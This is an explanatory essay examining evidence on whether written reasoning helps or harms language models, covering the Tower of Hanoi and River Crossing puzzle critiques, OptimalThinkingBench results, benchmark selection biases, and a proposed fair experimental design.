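One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

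The researchers asked for every move and allowed at most 64,000 tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model that understood the puzzle perfectly would still fail with 13 or more disks. It would also fail with 12 if it wrote the full list once while thinking and again as its answer, as the prompt asked it to.

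Lawsen found a worse fault in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers used a three-person boat for the larger groups, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a boat for *k* people, where *k* is less than 4, can get at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, which is five pairs for a three-person boat. Puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and the models got zero for not solving them.

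Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. They also pointed to failures that these faults don't explain. Models mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. On towers of eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the token limit.

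Lawsen's first draft attributed the tower result to a token limit. He assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where they began to fail. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen accepted that the failures come well before the real limit. He then suggested that models choose to stop early, since some had written that they would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an incomplete list but not a wrong move at move 40.

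Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows the models could state the method, but carrying it out is a different ability. The original team found that giving models the method in the prompt didn't help them list the moves correctly.

Those models therefore really did fail at eight disks and three pairs. But the claim that these failures reveal a fundamental barrier now looks weak, because some of the best current models can follow 1,000 room swaps without a mistake, which is about as many steps as a ten-disk tower requires.

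Thinking models handled larger puzzles than their counterparts before failing, so the failures on large puzzles also weren't evidence that written reasoning does harm. Only the result on the smallest puzzles suggests harm, and it rests on 25 attempts per model at each size, so a single attempt changes a score by 4 points. The researchers also analysed only replies in the requested format. This avoids counting unreadable replies as wrong, but it could favour whichever mode produced more unreadable replies.

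### Is the direct answer a fair opponent?

A long chain of thought uses far more computation than a short answer, so comparing one of each is unfair. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma et al., 2025) tested "NoThinking", in which a reasoning model skips its usual thinking. Shojaee and colleagues cite it as evidence that, with equal token budgets, models without thinking can match thinking models on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME problems.

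Their own tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models confirmed this only in part. Thinking and direct answering scored about the same on MATH-500, but thinking did better on the 2024 AIME problems and led by more on the 2025 ones. The larger lead could mean that the 2025 problems needed more reasoning, or that the models had seen some of the 2024 problems during training. People found the 2025 set easier, which favors the second explanation. A model can recall an answer without reasoning, so leaked problems would make direct answering look stronger than it is.

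These comparisons measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a direct answer is right 30% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of five will be right 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Having five attempts is useful when a program can pick out the right answer, but much less useful to a person who can't tell which one is right.

Many "direct" answers also contain reasoning. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy questions and hard problems. The table shows four models that can run with thinking on or off, so each comparison uses the same weights. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers with thinking off, then on.

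| Model | Easy questions | Hard problems | Average tokens on hard problems, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 / 93.8 | 6.9 / 29.2 | 1,943 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 / 98.1 | 14.0 / 47.7 | 2,223 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 / 98.3 | 18.9 / 55.5 | 1,501 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 / 99.3 | 32.1 / 58.3 | 2,229 |

This comparison, like the one in *BrainBench*, measures only the effect of *more* reasoning, because a model that writes 2,000 tokens on a problem is not answering directly. If the first few hundred tokens of reasoning improve a model's answer and the next ten thousand make it worse, such a test could make reasoning look harmful overall.

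Using the same weights doesn't guarantee a fair baseline either. Training a model mostly to think at length may weaken its performance with thinking off, which would make thinking look more useful than it is. The benchmark shows no clear sign of this in Qwen3. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B did better on both sets than Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with no thinking mode, which scored 93.6% and 5.1%. But Qwen3-8B is slightly larger and was trained differently, so its score with thinking off may still be lower than it could have been.

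### Easy questions and hand-picked tasks

Thinking improved all four models' accuracy, even on easy questions. Yet turning it on lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the benchmark's main measure for those questions from 95.8 to 16.3. That measure gives a right answer less credit the more thinking tokens it uses. An answer gets 60% of a point if it uses 400 tokens and nothing if it uses more than 1,000. The measure is a sensible way to track wasted computation, but a low score doesn't mean that the model answered fewer questions correctly.

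The easy questions also leave little room for improvement. The researchers had a model write most of them with answers, then answer each one eight more times, and kept only those on which all eight replies matched the original answer. Qwen3-8B already scored 95.9% with thinking off, so thinking could add at most 4.1 points, a limit known as a *ceiling effect*. If two modes both score 99% on easy questions, the test can't show which would do better on harder ones.

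Aggarwal and colleagues also chose most of the hard problems based on how models performed on them. They started with 100 reasoning tasks and kept the 11 on which a small model with thinking beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 points. This selection suits a benchmark meant to catch models that reason too little. But the benchmark can't show how often reasoning helps, because the researchers had already removed the tasks on which reasoning made little difference.

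Reporting only the tasks that show harm can make reasoning look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose reasoning has no effect on any of 20 tasks, and researchers test each one at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. The chance that at least one shows a significant loss is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). If they publish only that task, readers can't tell that the loss was due to chance. Selective publication probably inflated the sport-psychology averages this way. Liu and colleagues reported all six of their tasks, but they had chosen them because they expected harm.

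Single examples are even weaker evidence that thinking lowers performance overall. Aggarwal's team sampled 128 replies per model to find questions on which the two modes reliably differed. In three examples, the thinking model found the right answer, kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one. These examples show that thinking can cause errors, but the same kind of model can still do better with thinking on average.

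### A test that would isolate a real cost

Researchers could train one model equally to answer directly and to reason in text, rewarding right answers in both modes, so that they could test the same weights in each. They would also train two more copies of the starting model, each in only one mode. If the direct-only copy scored higher than the shared model did when answering directly, the shared model would be an unfair baseline.

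Before testing, researchers would publish the full list of tasks and the rule for choosing them. The rule might take every task in a public collection on which direct answering scored between 30% and 80% in a pilot with separate questions, so that reasoning could either raise or lower the score. For puzzles, a program would confirm that each has a solution that fits within the token limit.

In the direct condition, the reply would have to begin with the answer. The researchers would write at least five prompts for each mode, with equal care, and try them out on practice questions. They would report the result for each prompt, because an average can hide one very bad prompt.

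Researchers would sort replies into right, wrong, unreadable and cut off, and report all four. People who didn't know which mode produced each reply would review the unreadable ones. If any remained unclear, the researchers would calculate the drop in performance twice, counting those replies first as wrong and then as right.

The researchers would compare the modes question by question. Suppose each mode gets about 80% of 1,000 questions right, and only one mode is right on 100 of them. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is then about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if they treated the two sets of answers as unrelated.

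Finally, experimenters would run the comparison twice, once with one attempt per mode and once with equal computation. If reasoning uses 1,000 tokens and a direct answer uses 20, the model in direct mode could answer about 50 times and submit its most common answer, which doesn't require knowing which answer is right. The same design could test the effect of requiring readable reasoning by comparing it with unrestricted reasoning, as long as both models had the same total number of tokens and the same chance to work privately first.

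If reasoning scored lower than direct answering with one attempt each, on most prompts and however the researchers counted unclear replies, the written steps would be leading the model away from answers it could otherwise give. If it scored lower only when both methods used equal computation, the steps would still be helping, but less than using the same number of tokens for repeated direct answers.
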